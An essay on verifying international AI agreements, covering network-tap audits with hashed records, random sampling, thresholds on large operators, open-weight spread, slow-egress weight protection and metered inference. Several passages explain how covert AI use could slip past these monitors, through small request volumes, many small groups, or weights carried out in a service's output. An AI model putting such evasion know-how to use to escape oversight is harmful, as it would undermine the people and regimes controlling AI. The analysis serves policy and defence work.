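*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on how rival states could monitor each other's data centres, argues that aggregate figures are not enough to catch covert development or deployment. Such figures include the total computation used to train a model and the split between training and inference. If two states agreed to run only approved models and to ban uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns, a site's totals would provide little information about compliance with either rule.

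According to the draft, the hardest violation to catch is a state secretly running an approved model for a banned purpose. The model, the chips and the amount of computing can all match what the state declared, and only the text going in and out is different. The author reasons that a system able to catch this would also catch unapproved models and secret training runs. It would need evidence of every individual job.

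The draft proposes collecting this evidence with network taps, which record the traffic to and from the chips. The operator keeps the data, and the inspectors get only a hash, a short code computed from the data that would no longer match if anyone altered it. Inspectors then pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to feed the matching data into an isolated computer on the site, which checks it against the rules and reports only the result. One failed check is enough to expose a state that is hiding violations.

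Random checks, though, are more likely to sample a large violation than a small one. If inspectors examine one request in a million, they have a 63 per cent chance of sampling at least one request from an operation that makes a million, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if the operation makes a thousand. An attempted attack on AISI's simulated network can use 100 million tokens. If each request loads 100,000 tokens, that is about 1,000 requests, so inspectors would have to examine one request in a thousand to have a 63 per cent chance of sampling the attack. They would also have to recognise it, and a request to probe a server for weaknesses looks much the same in a crime as in an authorised security test.

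The author accepts that some evasion will be too small to matter, and asks readers what scale would matter. For training, that scale might be a number of operations, but for inference it depends on the use, since a few thousand requests could be harmless or a complete attack.

The system is also designed for guarded buildings with cameras, inspected cabling and controlled entry. The target cost is less than 10 per cent of the hardware's price, and ideally less than 1 per cent. At $40,000 per chip, 24 H100s cost $960,000, and 1 per cent of that is $9,600, which would not pay a guard for a year. Detailed inspection is therefore practical mainly at large sites, where it can reveal small-scale misuse.

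### The case for watching only large operators

Rules for large operators affect few people directly. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares Plan A with American rules on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register with the government and submit to inspection. Plan A would treat chip factories, chip buyers and data centres in much the same way, and would leave phones and laptops alone. He reports the forecasters' estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble secretly. That estimate has little bearing on inference, since a single desktop computer could run much of the fraud campaign that Puri modelled.

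How intrusive the rules are depends on what inspectors do inside a data centre. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would give governments physical access to nearly everything that passes through AI, which by then would include most business, politics and engineering. One of the scenario's creators replied in a comment that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, and that the plan would still work with far more private inference. Counting chips avoids this problem but can't distinguish a banned use from a permitted one. A system that disclosed only the results of random checks would be a compromise, if engineers could make it secure.

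The argument for ignoring small operators is strongest for automated research. If experiments have to approach frontier size, anyone trying to overtake the leading companies needs a large aggregation, so a regulator would know where to look. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the Plan A team estimated that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal, and around a 10 per cent chance of building an AI at the level of top human experts before 2040. The team put the chance that the deal itself would collapse or weaken badly by then at around 50 per cent.

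The same comment explains why the plan would also monitor legal inference. A covert project could run experiments on its hidden chips and rent the agents that design them from an ordinary AI service. In the Athanor project, renting the agents cost about a tenth as much as the experiments, so their use would barely show up in the service's totals. Plan A relies on monitors noticing that customers are using the agents for AI research.

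In 2023, Pilz, Heim and Brown made a different argument for concentrating on large operators. As chips and algorithms improve, the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls, so more people can reach that level. But those with the most compute use the same improvements to reach still higher levels. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first among a few large developers, and governments can require those developers to test for them and share what they find. The public then has some time to prepare before the capabilities spread.

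The length of the warning depends on how the capability spreads. If training efficiency triples every year, an operator with 1,000 chips would have to wait a little over four years to train what an operator with 100,000 can train now. At the 1.5-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and others estimated for small-scale training, the wait would be more than eleven years. But few people who misuse a model train it themselves. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so in practice the warning lasts only months unless developers stop publishing weights.

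A few months' warning can still be useful. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview showed in April 2026 what later open-weight models might be able to do. According to Alexander, the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, over fears of hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back after Anthropic promised further safeguards. But a warning helps only if someone recognises it, and Axios concluded that OpenAI missed several before the attack on Hugging Face.

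### Dangerous models on unmonitored chips

Once people outside the large developers have a dangerous model, a regime that watches only large aggregations can do little to control its use. The defence from early warning and the defence from experiments both concern how people create models, so they offer no protection against someone who downloads one and runs it on three rented servers.

Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware universities have, a deal between states that distrust each other will become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Small hardware is already enough for some harmful uses of inference. It would also be enough for attacks like the simulated one on a company network if open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview.

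Falling inference costs would make this worse, because a fixed threshold would cover less of the danger every year and regulators would have to keep lowering it. Aguirre expects his limits to cover more as chips get faster, because he defines them in operations per second. They would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually to single chips. His rules would keep up with better hardware but become more intrusive, and they would still fall behind if better algorithms let the same number of operations do more.

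Readers of the AI Futures Project announcement of Plan A disagreed about whether such algorithms would appear. One thought researchers would probably publish a method efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware, even if giant clusters were limited. Another replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, so a small laboratory would be unlikely to discover such a method. A third pointed out that if the American and Chinese governments both knew of one, each could secretly run many copies, and asked how a deal could remain stable. None offered a calculation, but the last question applies to any treaty that relies on counting chips. The 3 million hidden H100e in Plan A would be a much greater threat if their owners had a very capable model to run on them.

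Small operators can also do harm collectively, even without a common plan. Three million H100e could supply 125,000 groups with 24 chips each, and none of them would come near the threshold of thousands of chips under one controller. If each group attacked different victims, the total harm could match that of a large operation. Estimating how many groups would want to do this requires evidence about criminals, since chip counts don't measure it.

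### Protecting weights, policing access and preparing for misuse

Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that small-scale uses of compute would probably need approaches beyond compute governance. Other measures could stop dangerous models from spreading, make them harder to misuse or limit the damage.

Plan A would protect the strongest models' parameters from theft by keeping them in guarded data centres, where staff search people for storage devices and the outgoing connection is so slow that copying the parameters out would take decades. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters at one byte each, making the copy take 20 years would mean limiting the connection to about 2.5 kilobytes a second. One or two H100s can write that much text. A site that served customers with 1,000 chips would send about 1.8 megabytes a second, enough to carry the parameters out in ten days. A slow connection can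 therefore protect a model that a few researchers use, but the operator of a public service also has to check that the outgoing data is text the model wrote.

Protecting the parameters is pointless if the developer intends to publish them. Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, without trying to find copies of existing ones. Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom and doubts that it would work out as well as the forecasters hope. He argues for it because nobody can attach a provider's safeguards to a model that runs on the user's own machine. The Plan A team member who answered the critical essay thought the plan would still work without the ban.

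*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, recommends combining safeguards, rules on how people use models, and investment in public resilience. It supports openness where society can manage the risks, but warns that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor and respond to misuse.

Providers can screen requests, check who their customers are and ban accounts, which is how Anthropic dealt with GTG-1002. They are also the only parties in the regimes described here who routinely see individual misuse, but seeing it is not always enough to prevent harm. Alexander quotes an account of a February 2026 mass shooting in Canada that killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to tell the authorities. The company's leaders decided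 that the posts did not meet their threshold for a credible and imminent threat.

Aguirre suggests regulating individual users through their chips. In his scheme, called metered inference, a chip would perform a licensed amount of work and then stop until a regulator renewed the licence. He says that current AI chips already have the hardware for a first version. Metering could cover a three-server deployment, but only if its chips had shipped with the feature switched on. It would also let regulators disable any licensed chip, which weakens the claim that compute rules leave ordinary users alone.

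Other defences work regardless of where the attacker runs the model. A company can confirm large payments by calling a number it already has, which would stop many email scams whether a person or a model wrote them. Social media platforms can make it harder to open thousands of accounts. A novice with advice from a model still needs a laboratory and materials, so suppliers can check who is buying. Hugging Face shut the agents out of its own systems without knowing whose they were.
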